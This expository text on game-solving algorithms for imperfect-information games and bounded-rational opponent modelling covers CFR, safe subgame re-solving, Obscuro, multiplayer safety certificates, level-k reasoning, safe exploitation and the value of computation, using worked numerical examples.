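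An *information abstraction* merges information sets, so the player acts the same way in all of them. Some merging is exact. Hold'em has 1,326 two-card starting hands, but only 169 distinct ones, because the suits are interchangeable before any shared cards appear. In *Constructing Imperfect Recall Abstractions to Solve Large Extensive-Form Games*, Čermák, Lisý and Bošanský (2018) recount that exact merging was enough to solve a simplified poker game with 3.1 billion positions, but didn't shrink larger games enough. Designers then began putting similar but unequal hands into shared buckets. An *action abstraction* leaves out actions, such as all but a few bet sizes. If the blueprint covers only bets of $100 and $200 and the opponent bets $150, the program has to translate that bet into one it has a plan for.

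The choice of buckets can matter as much as their number. Li and Huang (2026), in *Effective, Efficient, and General Information Abstraction for Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games*, grouped the 1,081 hands a player can hold in the last betting round of hold'em. One method grouped hands by their chance of winning. The other first ran 500 rounds of a solver on the full game, then grouped hands with similar expected payoffs at each decision. The table shows exploitability as a share of the pot:

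| Hands grouped by | 20 buckets | 50 buckets | 200 buckets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 0.53% | 0.33% | 0.19% |
| Expected payoffs at each decision | 0.50% | 0.24% | 0.14% |

The methods differ more when no single number describes how strong a hand is. In a variant where each player competes on two boards at once, grouping hands by one overall ranking made the strategy more than nine times as exploitable as grouping them by expected payoffs, when each method used 20 buckets. But grouping by expected payoffs requires running the solver for some rounds on the full game, so it can't be used on games that don't fit in memory.

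### When a finer abstraction plays worse

More buckets reduced exploitability in each of those tests, but they don't always. Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues, in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, gave examples in which a strictly finer abstraction produces a more exploitable strategy. This small game shows how it can happen. Both players see a card that is equally likely to be red or black, and then they move at the same time. Boris pays Anna these amounts:

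| Anna's action | Red, Boris goes left | Red, Boris goes right | Black, Boris goes left | Black, Boris goes right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Bold | 4 | 0 | −4 | −4 |

Suppose the abstraction ignores the card's colour for both players. Anna's best strategy is then to always play safe, which also guarantees her 1 in the real game, the most she can guarantee there. Now suppose the abstraction lets Anna use the colour but still merges red and black for Boris. He has to go left on both, because he would lose 7 by going right on black. Anna's equilibrium strategy in this abstraction is to play boldly on red, for an average of 2.5. In the real game, Boris can see the colour, so he goes right on red and left on black, and Anna averages only 0.5.

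The finer abstraction let Anna exploit a weakness that only the simplified Boris had. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) cites a theorem that in two-player zero-sum games, if the designer abstracts only one player, a finer abstraction never gives that player a more exploitable equilibrium strategy. But the game keeps much of its size if the opponent is left unabstracted.

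Čermák and colleagues' programs start with a very coarse abstraction and refine it while solving the game. They compare the solver's progress with what theory predicts for the full game and restore information wherever progress falls short. In two-player zero-sum games, the result provably converges to an equilibrium of the full game. In their experiments, the best of these programs sometimes needed only 0.9% of the original information sets.

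### Learning a strategy from regret

*Counterfactual regret minimization*, or CFR, is the most widely used method for solving the abstract game. The program plays both sides over many rounds. After each round, it computes how much better or worse each action would have done than the strategy it used, and adds the difference to that action's total regret. In the next round, it chooses each action with a probability proportional to its positive regret, and ignores actions with negative regret. If no action has positive regret, it chooses evenly. In the coin game, the first four rounds go like this:

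| Round | Anna guesses Heads | Boris sets Heads | Anna's regret afterwards, Heads / Tails | Boris's regret afterwards, Heads / Tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | −0.25 / 0.25 | 0.25 / −0.25 |
| 2 | 0% | 100% | 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.25 / −2.25 |
| 3 | 75% | 100% | 1.00 / −0.50 | 0.25 / −2.00 |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 / −1.50 | 0.25 / −1.00 |

In the first round, guessing Heads would have earned Anna 0.5, guessing Tails would have earned 1, and her even mixture earned 0.75. Her regrets are therefore −0.25 for Heads and 0.25 for Tails, so she always guesses Tails in round 2. But Boris now always chooses Heads, so she earns nothing. The strategies keep swinging, but their averages over all rounds approach the equilibrium.

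In a larger game, CFR makes this calculation separately at every information set. It weights each possible position in the set by the probability that chance and the opponent would lead there, as though the player had been trying to reach it. This assumption is why the method is called "counterfactual". The player's regret for the whole game is at most the sum of the regrets at the individual information sets.

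At an information set with k actions and payoffs with a range of D, total regret after T rounds is at most D√(kT). If both players' average regret over the whole game is at most ε, neither can gain more than 2ε by deviating from the average strategies. In the coin game, D and k are both 2, so 80,000 rounds are enough to bring average regret to at most 0.01 and Anna's exploitability to at most 0.02. CFR is therefore a bounded-loss shortcut in two-player zero-sum games, and in practice it converges much faster than these bounds guarantee.

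CFR still requires a lot of computation and storage for large games. Brown and Sandholm report that one variant needed nearly 8 million core-hours to essentially solve limit hold'em, and that its data would have filled 262 tebibytes without compression.

*Regret-based pruning* temporarily skips actions that can't yet affect the strategy. After round 2, Boris's regret for Tails is −2.25, and it can rise by at most 1 per round while he chooses Heads. He can't choose Tails in the next three rounds, so the program can skip everything that would follow from it during that time. It then catches up in one pass by computing a best response to Anna's average strategy over the skipped rounds. Unlike forward pruning, regret-based pruning returns to a branch before it could affect the strategy.

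Brown and Sandholm's version also deletes the stored data for skipped branches and recalculates it when needed. They prove that in two-player zero-sum games, it eventually needs to store data only for actions that are part of a best response to some equilibrium. It reduced memory use about tenfold in medium-sized games and by more in larger ones, though in some games it saves no memory. The first rounds still need memory for the whole game, unless the program starts from the solution to a smaller abstraction.

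### Re-solving with a choice for the opponent

During play, a program can compute a more detailed strategy for the part of the game it has reached. Burch, Johanson and Bowling (2013), in *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition*, found the first way to do this without losing the guarantee for the whole game. Their search starts with an added decision for the opponent, called the *resolving gadget*. For each piece of private information the opponent might have, he can either play on or stop and receive what he could have got against the blueprint.

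Suppose Anna's blueprint is to guess Heads with probability 2/3. Boris then pays 2/3 on average whichever side he chose, so stopping costs him 2/3 in both cases. The gadget gives the two sides equal weight, because only Boris's own choice made one likelier than the other, and the search makes no assumption about that choice. For each of Anna's strategies, he stops or plays on, whichever costs him less:

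| Anna guesses Heads | Boris pays if the coin shows Heads | Boris pays if the coin shows Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 (plays on) | 0.67 (stops) | 0.33 |
| Half the time | 0.50 (plays on) | 0.67 (stops) | 0.58 |
| Two-thirds of the time | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Always | 0.67 (stops) | 0 (plays on) | 0.33 |

Always guessing Tails is no longer optimal. Anna does best by guessing Heads two-thirds of the time, because any other frequency lets Boris pay less on one side of the coin.

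The same reasoning gives a theorem. Suppose Anna follows her new strategy in the part she re-solves and the blueprint everywhere else. Then

exploitability of the combined strategy ≤ exploitability of the blueprint.

Anna can always keep the blueprint, which gives Boris no reason to play on. A strategy that let him gain with any private information would score lower than the blueprint in the gadget, so it can't be an equilibrium. Boris therefore can't expect to do better in the re-solved part than before, and nothing has changed elsewhere.

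The theorem holds for two-player zero-sum games with a correct model. The search must include every position consistent with what both players have seen, the stopping payments must equal the opponent's best-response values against the blueprint, and the program must solve the gadget to equilibrium. If the program re-solves later, it must start from the strategy and values it computed last time. *Student of Games* (2021) describes a program that re-solves in this way at every decision. The program needs only two summaries of the earlier play: its own probability of having reached this point with each possible hand, and the values promised to the opponent.

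An error in those values weakens the guarantee. Suppose Anna wrongly believes that Boris would lose only 0.5 by stopping when the coin shows Heads. She can then guess Heads with any probability from 1/2 to 2/3 and still solve the gadget perfectly. But if she chooses 1/2, Boris can limit her expected payoff to 0.5 by choosing Heads. In practice, Kubicek and colleagues use a neural network to estimate the values that result when both players follow the blueprint, instead of the exact best-response values, which can make the search too cautious.

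### Choosing among safe strategies

A safe strategy isn't necessarily a good one. If Anna's blueprint guesses Heads half the time, Boris pays 0.5 on average with Heads and 1 with Tails. The gadget compares each case with the blueprint separately and doesn't let Boris pay less in either, so Anna must keep guessing Heads half the time. This guarantees her only 0.5, although she could guarantee 2/3 by making him pay more with Heads and less with Tails.

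In other games, many strategies of very different quality solve the gadget. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) gives an example in which Anna gets 1 for any correct guess and 0 for a wrong one, but can also forfeit and lose 1. Suppose her blueprint forfeits half the time and guesses Heads otherwise. She then averages 0 when the coin shows Heads and −0.5 when it shows Tails. Any strategy that does at least as well in both cases solves the gadget, including the blueprint itself, even though forfeiting only lowers her payoff.

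*Max-margin* solving chooses the strategy with the largest minimum improvement over the blueprint. Here that strategy is to guess Heads 75% of the time and Tails 25%, which improves both cases by 0.75. This guarantees Anna 0.25, compared with −0.5 under the blueprint. But guessing evenly would guarantee her 0.5 and also solves the resolving gadget. Max-margin solving doesn't choose it because the blueprint was worse with Tails, so a smaller payoff there counts as the same improvement.

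Kubíček and colleagues instead keep the resolving gadget and assume that the opponent sometimes plays on by mistake. They set the relative chances of these mistakes from the blueprint. Anna then always loses something by forfeiting, so the program stops doing it. In this example that guarantees her at least 0, which is better than the blueprint but worse than max-margin. They prove that for every ordinary solution of the gadget, some refined solution is at least as good against everything the opponent might hold.

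In tests on small versions of poker, Liar's dice and the card game Goofspiel, the method consistently did at least as well as ordinary solutions and sometimes reduced exploitability by more than half. Unsafe search also did well when the blueprint was poor, but its advantage disappeared as the blueprint improved. The refined resolving gadget performed about as well as unsafe search and kept the guarantee, though it needed more solver rounds to converge.

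### Obscuro searches only some of the possible positions

The safety theorem requires the program to include every position that the players' shared knowledge allows. In two-player hold'em, that is at most about 1.6 million combinations of hands. In Fog of War chess, each player sees only the squares their own pieces can move to, and wins by capturing the king. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) calculate in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* that this set can contain 10¹⁸ positions in that game. One player's information set often contains a million positions.

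The program Obscuro keeps a list of all positions consistent with its observations, but samples at most a few hundred for each search. It combines these positions with the tree left over from its previous move, then alternates between solving the tree with a form of CFR and extending it. Stockfish evaluates the new positions. To keep the tree small, Obscuro removes a position once it can deduce that the opponent knows Obscuro has ruled that position out. Poker programs would keep such positions, because what a player would do there can still influence what the opponent does elsewhere.

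Zhang and Sandholm acknowledge that this can remove something relevant, so the method isn't always sound. The evaluations are another approximation, because Stockfish assesses each position as though both players could see the whole board. For support, Obscuro relies on its results:

| Opponent | Games | Obscuro's score |
|---|---|---|
| Best previous program | 1,000 | 85.1% |
| Human players rated 1450 to 2006 | 100 | 97% |
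| Top-ranked human player | 20 | 80% (16 wins, 4 losses) |

Obscuro also limits how much it randomises, mixing among at most three moves and only when it judges that mixing is safe. With this limit, it scored 70.2% against a version without the limit. But more predictable play could also be easier for a well-prepared opponent to exploit. The top human had one night to study the first ten games, which is a much weaker test than the training that produced the attacks on KataGo.

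Improving how Obscuro evaluates positions helped more than any single improvement to its search. Obscuro scored 81.9% against a version of itself that evaluated positions only by material and the number of visible squares. Even that simpler version scored 55% against the previous best program. Doubling Obscuro's thinking time from 1/16 to 1/8 of a second gave it a score of 56.4% against itself at the shorter time, but doubling from 8 seconds to 16 gave only 52.3%.

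### More than two players

Pluribus, a program that plays six-player poker at a superhuman level, also refines a blueprint during play, but no theorem guarantees that its refinements are safe. With three players, part of what Boris loses can go to the third player instead of Anna.

Li and Huang (2026), in *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*, illustrate this with a small game. In the version below, Anna can wait or raid, Boris can stay or leave, and a third player, Clara, has no choice to make. Each cell lists the payoffs to Anna, Boris and Clara:

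| | Boris stays | Boris leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Anna waits | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Anna raids | 0, −1, 1 | −1, 0, 1 |

In the blueprint, Anna waits and Boris stays, and nobody can gain by deviating. If Anna's search switches her to raiding, her own payoff against the blueprint stays at 0. But Boris now gets -1 if he stays and 0 if he leaves, so the strategies are no longer an equilibrium. Checking whether Boris can get more than his blueprint payoff doesn't reveal the problem, because that payoff was also 0. The change is visible in Clara's payoff, which has risen by 1.

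Li and Huang measure safety by the *best-response gap*, the most that any one player could gain by deviating while the others keep to their strategies. They prove that re-solving one player's strategy in one part of the game changes the gap by a limited amount:

new gap ≤ old gap + A + M + Θ + ε.

The term A is the most the re-solving player could gain in that part of the game if the others followed the blueprint. M is the total, across opponents, of how much more each could earn by best responding to the new strategy than the blueprint's value for that opponent. In the game with Clara, M is 1 and the other terms are 0. Θ is an upper limit on how much the change can alter the players' total payoff, so it is 0 in poker without a house fee. ε is the part of A that the new strategy does not achieve.

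The gap can rise even in a two-player game where re-solving is safe. Suppose Boris can leave and win 1 from Anna, or stay and let her decide whether to take 1 from him. In the blueprint, he stays and she takes nothing, so each could gain 1 by deviating. If Anna switches to taking the 1 after searching, Boris could gain 2 by leaving, and the gap doubles. Her strategy is no more exploitable than before, because Boris could already win 1 from her by leaving. The term A accounts for the increase in the gap.

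After each search, the program can compute a tighter form of this bound, which Li and Huang call a certificate. If the certificate allows the gap to rise by more than a chosen tolerance, the program keeps the blueprint. They tested this with a tolerance of 0.02 antes on Kuhn and Leduc poker, two very small poker games. An update counts as harmful if it raises the gap by more than the tolerance:

| Game | Search method | Harmful updates without the check | Updates the check accepts |
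|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, 3 players | Best response to the blueprint | 80% | 5% |
| Kuhn, 3 players | Standard resolving gadget | 29% | 41% |
| Kuhn, 3 players | Gadget weighted as in Pluribus | 20% | 43% |
| Leduc, 3 players | Best response to the blueprint | 12% | 80% |
| Leduc, 3 players | Standard resolving gadget | 2% | 86% |
| Leduc, 3 players | Gadget weighted as in Pluribus | 2% | 87% |
| Kuhn, 6 players | Best response to the blueprint | 100% | 0% |
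| Kuhn, 6 players | Standard resolving gadget | 36% | 64% |

The paper's headline figure, that 12% to 100% of unchecked updates are harmful, comes from playing a best response to the blueprint, the riskiest of the three methods. The standard gadget produced harmful updates much less often. The check rejected every harmful update, but also some safe ones. With the standard gadget on three-player Kuhn poker, 29% of updates were harmful and the check accepted 41%, so the remaining 30% were safe updates that it rejected.

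In six-player Kuhn poker, the check took about 27 seconds, compared with 170 minutes for the search, but that game uses a deck of only seven cards. The theorem also requires a search to the end of the game, while programs for large games usually stop earlier and estimate the rest. Li and Huang call this the main open problem, so the certificate doesn't yet cover a depth-limited search in full-size poker.

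Increases in the gap also add up, so ten accepted updates can raise it by 0.2. The gap accounts for only one player deviating at a time, so an agent whose opponents all depart from the blueprint, or work together, can lose more than the certificate indicates.

The evidence for Pluribus's success is therefore its results in actual poker games. According to Zhang and Sandholm, its searches were feasible because it used shortcuts specific to poker. Neither the results nor the shortcuts are evidence of how the same approach would perform in a negotiation between six companies.

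### Self-play without search

An agent can also learn to handle hidden information without searching during play. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a neural network to play Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players spread armies across a map and try to capture the opponent's base. Each player sees only their own territory, the squares next to it, and a count of everyone's land and troops. The network started with random moves and trained for seven days on four graphics processors, learning from wins and losses against itself.

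Over two months on the game's public ranking, it won 946 of 1,147 rated one-on-one games and finished first in all ten weekly tables. It also beat the two strongest human players, 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

The network seems to have learned to estimate where the hidden base is. Straka and colleagues divided the map into 64 blocks and examined the part of the network that tracked the base most closely. After first contact with the enemy, but before the base was visible, this part focused on the correct block 32% of the time and came within one block 79% of the time. Random guessing would do so about 2% and 12% of the time.

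These results don't set an upper limit on how much an opponent could exploit the network. It lost 40 of 346 games against players rated below 80, but that doesn't prove a weakness, because even an equilibrium strategy sometimes loses when information is hidden. An opponent trained to beat it would be a better test, as it was for KataGo. The game also has team and free-for-all versions, but Straka and colleagues trained the network only for one-on-one play.

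Kubicek and colleagues combine self-play with re-solving. Their network learns a blueprint by self-play, then continues training during play on the part of the game it has reached. During this extra training, a small temporary network makes the opponent's choice to stop or play on. In Battleship, this method won over 80% of games against an opponent that didn't continue training. In games small enough to measure exploitability exactly, the extra training made weak blueprints substantially less exploitable but strong ones very slightly more so. This increase is possible because the safety theorem covers only an exact solution of the gadget, and training on random samples only approximates one.

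## Predicting agents who also reason within limits

An agent that plays an equilibrium strategy often wins less than it could against an opponent who makes mistakes, and with more than two players the strategy isn't safe. In both cases the agent can gain by predicting what the others will do. Since their computation is also limited, it has to predict how far they will reason as well as what they want.

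### Levels of reasoning

In a standard example, each member of a large group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. In the only equilibrium, everyone picks 0. Iterated elimination also leads to 0, but only if everyone trusts everyone else to carry it through.

*Level-k* models assume people stop reasoning after a few steps. Level-0 players pick at random, so their average is 50. A level-1 player assumes everyone else is at level 0 and picks two-thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player assumes everyone else is at level 1 and picks 22.2. A level-3 player picks 14.8, and the picks approach 0 at higher levels.

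A player who reasons further than everyone else can lose this game. Suppose 20% of the group are at level 0, 40% at level 1, 30% at level 2 and 10% at level 3. The average guess is then 31.5 and the target is 21.0, so the level-2 guess of 22.2 is closer than the level-1 guess of 33.3 or the level-3 guess of 14.8. The equilibrium guess of 0 misses by 21.

In a *cognitive hierarchy*, each player expects the others to be a mixture of all lower levels, rather than only the level just below. A level-2 player in this group would expect one level-0 player for every two at level 1, so it would predict an average of 38.9 and guess 25.9. A level-3 player would guess 23.0.

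### Mistakes that depend on their cost

People also make mistakes when they act on their predictions. The *logit response* describes this by giving every action some probability, with better actions more likely:

P(a) = exp(λu(a)) / Σ exp(λu(b)), summed over all actions b.

Here u(a) is the expected payoff from action a, and λ measures how strongly payoffs influence the choice. At λ = 0 the player chooses at random, and as λ grows the choice approaches a best response. If two actions have expected payoffs of 1 and 0, a player with λ = 1 picks the better one 73% of the time, and a player with λ = 5 picks it 99.3% of the time. Mistakes are more common when the payoffs are closer together. If they differ by only 0.1, the player with λ = 5 picks the better action 62% of the time.

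The formula can show when it is safe to rely on another player to choose well. In the elimination example where the row player could lose 100 by choosing Up, she should choose it only if the column player picks Right by mistake less than once in 102 times. He gets 1 from Left and 0 from Right, so his error rate is 27% at λ = 1. It falls below one in 102 only when λ exceeds 4.6.

### The same game, different experience

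Callaway, Griffiths and Karreskog Rehbinder (2023), in *Rational Heuristics for One-Shot Games*, report a preregistered experiment in which 600 people each played 50 different games, with a new random match every time. Half of them mostly played games in which both players' interests agreed, and the other half mostly played games in which they conflicted. Four games were the same for everyone. In one of those, both players had the same three options, with these payoffs:

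| Own choice | Other player picks A | Other player picks B | Other player picks C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 9 |

A level-1 player picks B, which has the highest average payoff. A level-2 player picks A, the best response to B, and a level-3 player picks B again. Only level-0 players pick C, so level-k reasoning predicts that at most a third of people will choose it. Among people used to conflict, 97 of 300 chose C, compared with 187 of 300 among people used to common interests. The second group seem to have learned to look for outcomes that are good for both sides. An agent that had learned to predict one group would have misjudged the other, even if it knew the game completely.

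The researchers' own model assumes that people use whichever simple rules work best in the games they are used to, once the effort of thinking is counted against each rule. It identified the most common choice in 88% of new games, compared with 80% for a cognitive hierarchy with logit responses. Its advantage came mainly from games where players had common interests. The two models predicted about equally well where interests conflicted. On average, 75% of people made the most common choice, so predicting that choice correctly still leaves uncertainty about any one opponent.

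### Simple rules against competitors

The philosopher Kim Sterelny objected in 2003 that simple rules succeed in tasks where nothing responds to them but will fail against intelligent competitors. "Catching a ball is one problem; catching a liar is another," he wrote. In *A Map of Ecologically Rational Heuristics for Uncertain Strategic Worlds*, Spiliopoulos and Hertwig replied with simulations that matched ten decision rules against one another in randomly generated games, with 2 to 20 actions per player and up to 80% of the payoffs missing. In the competitive games, an outcome that was good for one player tended to be bad for the other.

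| Rule | Average, all games | Average, competitive games | Against its worst opponent, competitive games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 27.4 | 16.0 | −23.5 |
| Level 1, after removing the opponent's dominated actions | 27.7 | 16.4 | −21.6 |
| Level 2 | 24.7 | 12.4 | −39.1 |
| Equilibrium without randomising | 21.2 | 1.9 | −8.7 |
| Action with the highest guaranteed payoff | 17.5 | 12.5 | 3.8 |
| Random choice | 1.3 | −4.3 | −15.3 |

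The averages support their reply. Level 1 came within 0.3 points of the best rule, even though it ignores the opponent's payoffs. It also performed well with missing information, because one wrong payoff barely changes an average but can create or destroy an equilibrium. When 20% of payoffs were missing in competitive games, the equilibrium rule picked its full-information action less than 20% of the time.

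The last column supports Sterelny. Against its worst opponent in competitive games, level 1 did worse than choosing at random. That opponent was probably level 2, which is a best response to level 1. Choosing the action with the highest guaranteed payoff protected best. These figures cover only ten rules, and an opponent designed to beat one of them could do more damage.

Equilibrium play scored low partly because the rule never used a mixed equilibrium. It chose at random when a game had no pure equilibrium, as in 55% of competitive games with four actions and 93% of those with twenty. When Spiliopoulos and Hertwig counted only games with a pure equilibrium, the rule was among the best on average, though it still lagged in the worst case. They left out mixed equilibria partly because finding all the equilibria of a single 20-action game takes over eight hours. In a zero-sum game, however,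 a player needs only one equilibrium strategy, which a linear program finds quickly.

### Opponents who look only a few moves ahead

In a game with many steps, an opponent may be limited in how many moves ahead they can look. Suppose Anna can make a safe move worth 2 or leave a piece undefended. If Boris takes the piece, she gets 6, and if he ignores it, she gets −1. Minimax search chooses the safe move. But if Boris looks only one ply ahead and counts only material, he will take the piece and Anna will get 6.

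*Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kroer and Sandholm, 2020) studies how to plan against such an opponent. In its model, Anna knows how many plies Boris looks ahead and which evaluation function he uses. She commits to a complete strategy, and at each decision he picks the action with the highest expected evaluation at the end of his lookahead.

If Boris can see the whole position and looks only one ply ahead, Anna's later plans don't affect which moves he rates highest. She can list those moves at every position and then compute the best strategy to commit to in polynomial time, if he breaks ties by a fixed rule or in the way that hurts her most. If he looks further ahead or has hidden information to consider, his choices depend on her strategy, and finding the best one becomes NP-hard. It is also NP-hard if he breaks ties in her favour.

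Short lookahead alone may not be much of a weakness. In experiments on two recreational games, the limited player often got the full value of the game when its evaluation function matched the values of some equilibrium. But Kroer and Sandholm prove that accurate values aren't always enough to achieve this.

Anna's plan depends on her being right about Boris. If he looks two plies ahead, he ignores the piece, and she gets −1 instead of the 2 she could have had. Kroer and Sandholm acknowledge that an opponent can exploit such errors. They consider such exploitation unlikely from fare dodgers or an evolving population, which react to immediate rewards and don't set traps.

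### Deciding which models of others to compute

Anna can model Boris, his model of her, her model inside that one, and so on. If each of four agents models the other three, one level requires 1 model, two levels require 4, three require 13 and four require 40. Vidal and Durfee (1995), in *Recursive Agent Modeling Using Limited Rationality*, give a rule for computing only the models that are likely to change the agent's decision. The gain from computing a model is

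payoff of the new choice − payoff of the old choice − cost of the time,

with both payoffs based on the new prediction of what the others will do.

Suppose Anna plans to drive over a bridge and expects this to be worth 5. If she modelled Boris, she would learn that he will take the bridge too, which reduces its value to 2, and she would take a tunnel worth 4 instead. If computing the model lowers her payoff by 0.5, she gains 4 − 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 by modelling him. The tunnel should be compared with 2 because the bridge will be crowded whether or not she models him. Comparing it with her original estimate of 5 would make modelling Boris seem to leave her worse off.

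Anna doesn't know a model's result until she has computed it, so she estimates it from past choices in similar situations. She computes the model with the highest expected gain, updates her plan, and repeats this until no model has an expected gain above zero. If she has no model of someone, she treats all their actions as equally likely, as a level-1 player would.

Vidal and Durfee tested the rule in a simulation where four predators try to surround a prey that moves at random on a grid:

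| Method | Models computed per turn | Average turns to trap the prey |
|---|---|---|
| Always move closer to the prey | none | 42.0 |
| One level | 1 | never |
| Two levels | 4 | 23.4 |
| Three levels | 13 | 22.4 |
| Four levels | 40 | 17.3 |
| Only models with an expected gain | 4.2 | 18.5 |

Computing only selected models was almost as good as computing all forty. If computing one model takes 1% as long as making a move, the selective predators need a total time equal to 19.3 moves, and the four-level predators need 24.2.

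These figures leave out the work of building the table of estimates, which the researchers did in advance by running the full method to three or four levels on random situations. The predators also shared a goal and used the same payoff function, which made them easier to predict than competitors would be. The rule has no guarantee, because a model with no expected gain of its own may lead to a deeper model that would change the decision.

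### When everyone looks further ahead

An agent that looks further ahead than its rivals can gain from it, but if they all do the same, the result depends on the game. Mirrokni, Thain and Vetta (2018), in *On the Implications of Lookahead Search in Game Playing*, study players who each expect the next player to look one step less far than they do. In one of their examples, two firms take turns setting their output. With no production costs and a price of 1 minus total output, their model settles at these values:

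| How far the firms look ahead | Output of each | Price | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both one turn | 0.333 and 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.111 and 0.111 |
| One firm two turns, the other one | 0.400 and 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.120 and 0.090 |
| Both two turns | 0.375 and 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.094 and 0.094 |

A firm that looks two turns ahead produces more because it expects its rival to cut back in response. Whatever the rival does, looking two turns ahead is more profitable than looking one. But when both firms do it, each earns 16% less than if neither did. Each expects the other to produce 0.3125, but the other produces 0.375. Buyers gain more than the firms lose, so the total benefit to society rises by 5.5%. Looking further than two turns ahead brings society a smaller gain.

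Having every agent search deeper doesn't reliably improve the result for the group. In the auctions that search engines use to sell advertising space, bidders who look only one step ahead can end up with an allocation arbitrarily far from the best one. If they look two steps ahead and assume the least favourable next move, every equilibrium is optimal. In *basic-utility games*, a class of games about sharing resources, looking one step ahead always keeps the total benefit within a constant factor of the best possible, but looking two steps ahead can make it arbitrarily poor.

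### The price of acting on a prediction

In *matching pennies*, Anna and Boris each show one side of a coin. Anna wins 1 if the sides match and loses 1 if they don't. In equilibrium, both show Heads half the time and average 0. If Anna believes that Boris shows Heads 70% of the time, she expects to earn 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 per round by always showing Heads.

She can hedge by giving this best response a weight of w and equilibrium play a weight of 1 − w. If Boris shows Heads with probability q, she averages w(2q − 1):

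| Weight on the best response | Average if she is right | Average if Boris always shows Tails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.4 | −1 |

Anna gains 0.4w if she is right and can lose w if she is wrong. If the only alternative to her belief is that Boris always shows Tails, she needs to be at least 71% sure of it to break even. A smaller weight limits her loss, but she needs to be just as sure to break even.

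A long record of Boris's play may not justify the risk. While Anna plays her equilibrium strategy, all his strategies average 0, so he can show Heads 70% of the time without lowering his average, then switch to Tails once she starts to exploit the pattern. An opponent who isn't trying to deceive her may also adapt. Garrido-Merchán points out that an agent can correctly treat the others as part of its environment only while their strategies stay fixed, which they don't when the others are also learning.

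### Limiting the loss

*Safe exploitation* means acting on a prediction while limiting the loss if it is wrong. In a two-player zero-sum game, the weight w sets this limit. If the best response has exploitability E, mixing it into equilibrium play with weight w gives an average payoff at most wE below the value of the game. An agent that can accept a loss of L should therefore use a weight of at most L/E.

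It can often do better by searching all strategies within the same limit. Let v be the equilibrium value and t̂ the opponent's predicted strategy. The agent chooses its strategy s to

maximise u(s, t̂), subject to u(s, t) ≥ v − L for every t.

Suppose Anna plays rock-paper-scissors for stakes of 1 and accepts an average loss of up to 0.1 per round in the worst case. She expects Boris to play Rock half the time and Paper and Scissors a quarter of the time each. Her best response is Paper. If she commits to Paper in 10% of rounds and picks uniformly at random in the rest, she expects to gain 0.025 per round. The best strategy within her limit is to play Paper 43.3% of the time, Rock 33.3% and Scissors 23.3%, which doubles her expected gain to 0.05 per round with the same worst-case loss.

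In a repeated game, Anna can also limit her total loss. She could always show Heads in matching pennies until she is 5 behind, then return to equilibrium play for good. Her expected total loss is then at most 5, however long they play. If Boris shows Heads 70% of the time, bad luck will make her stop in only 1.4% of matches.

An agent can exploit a prediction without risking a result below the equilibrium value if it has already gained from an opponent's mistake. Suppose the rules also let Boris skip a round by paying Anna 0.3. If he does, she can show Heads with a weight of 0.3 in the next round. Even if he then shows Tails, her average over the two rounds is still at least the equilibrium value of 0. If her prediction is right, she gains another 0.12.

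Money won by luck doesn't count as such a gift. Suppose Anna wins an ordinary round, which happens half the time, and then risks the whole 1 by showing Heads. If Boris shows Tails, her average total over the two rounds is −0.5, because she gives back what she won and has no winnings to offset her loss when she loses the first round. Boris also gives her nothing by showing Heads 70% of the time against her equilibrium play, so in matching pennies she can't exploit that habit without some risk.

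Kroer and Sandholm describe how Libratus, the first program to play two-player no-limit hold'em at a superhuman level, used gifts in safe re-solving. It calculated the least the opponent must have lost through earlier mistakes (the gifts) and could give back up to that amount when it re-solved the rest of the hand, which left it more strategies to choose from. They also warn that adding an opponent model to a program that stops searching early and relies on learned values could make the program exploitable.

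## Deciding how long to think

Vidal and Durfee's predators computed a model of another agent only if they expected it to gain more than its time cost. An agent can apply the same test to any computation, such as searching one more ply or running one more simulation. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out the general theory around 1990, and Schut and Wooldridge, in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*, explain how it works. The agent always has a default action, the one that looks best so far. It can take that action now, or compute first and then take whichever action looks best. The *value of a computation* is

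expected payoff of the action chosen afterwards − expected payoff of the default action − cost of the delay.

The agent keeps performing the computation with the highest value. When no computation has a value above zero, it takes the default action.

Suppose Anna can choose A, which is worth 10, or B, which is equally likely to be worth 4 or 14. B is worth 9 on average, so A is her default. If she finds out what B is worth, she will choose B when it is worth 14 and A otherwise, for an average of 12. That is 2 more than A is worth, so finding out is worthwhile if it uses resources worth less than 2. If B were worth either 4 or 9, finding out would not help, because she would choose A in both cases.

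The harm from delay depends on what happens while the agent thinks. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) studies agents whose surroundings keep changing while they think, and compares acting on the current plan with using one more step to improve it. Waiting a second does little harm when a car is parked, but it may leave too little time to brake when the car is approaching a junction.

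### Stopping one step too early

A computation can be valuable because it makes a later computation worthwhile. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) therefore defines the exact value of a computation by assuming that the agent goes on to compute optimally, which makes the value intractable to calculate in general. Many programs instead use a *one-step rule*, which values each computation as though the agent had to act immediately after it.

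Suppose A is still worth 10, but B is worth 8 plus two unknown terms, each equally likely to be +2 or −2. If Anna learns one term, she will expect B to be worth either 10 or 6, so she can't do better than A. If she learns both, B is worth 12 a quarter of the time, which raises the average value of her choice to 10.5. The one-step rule gives learning either term a value of zero, even before counting the time it takes, so Anna acts without learning either.

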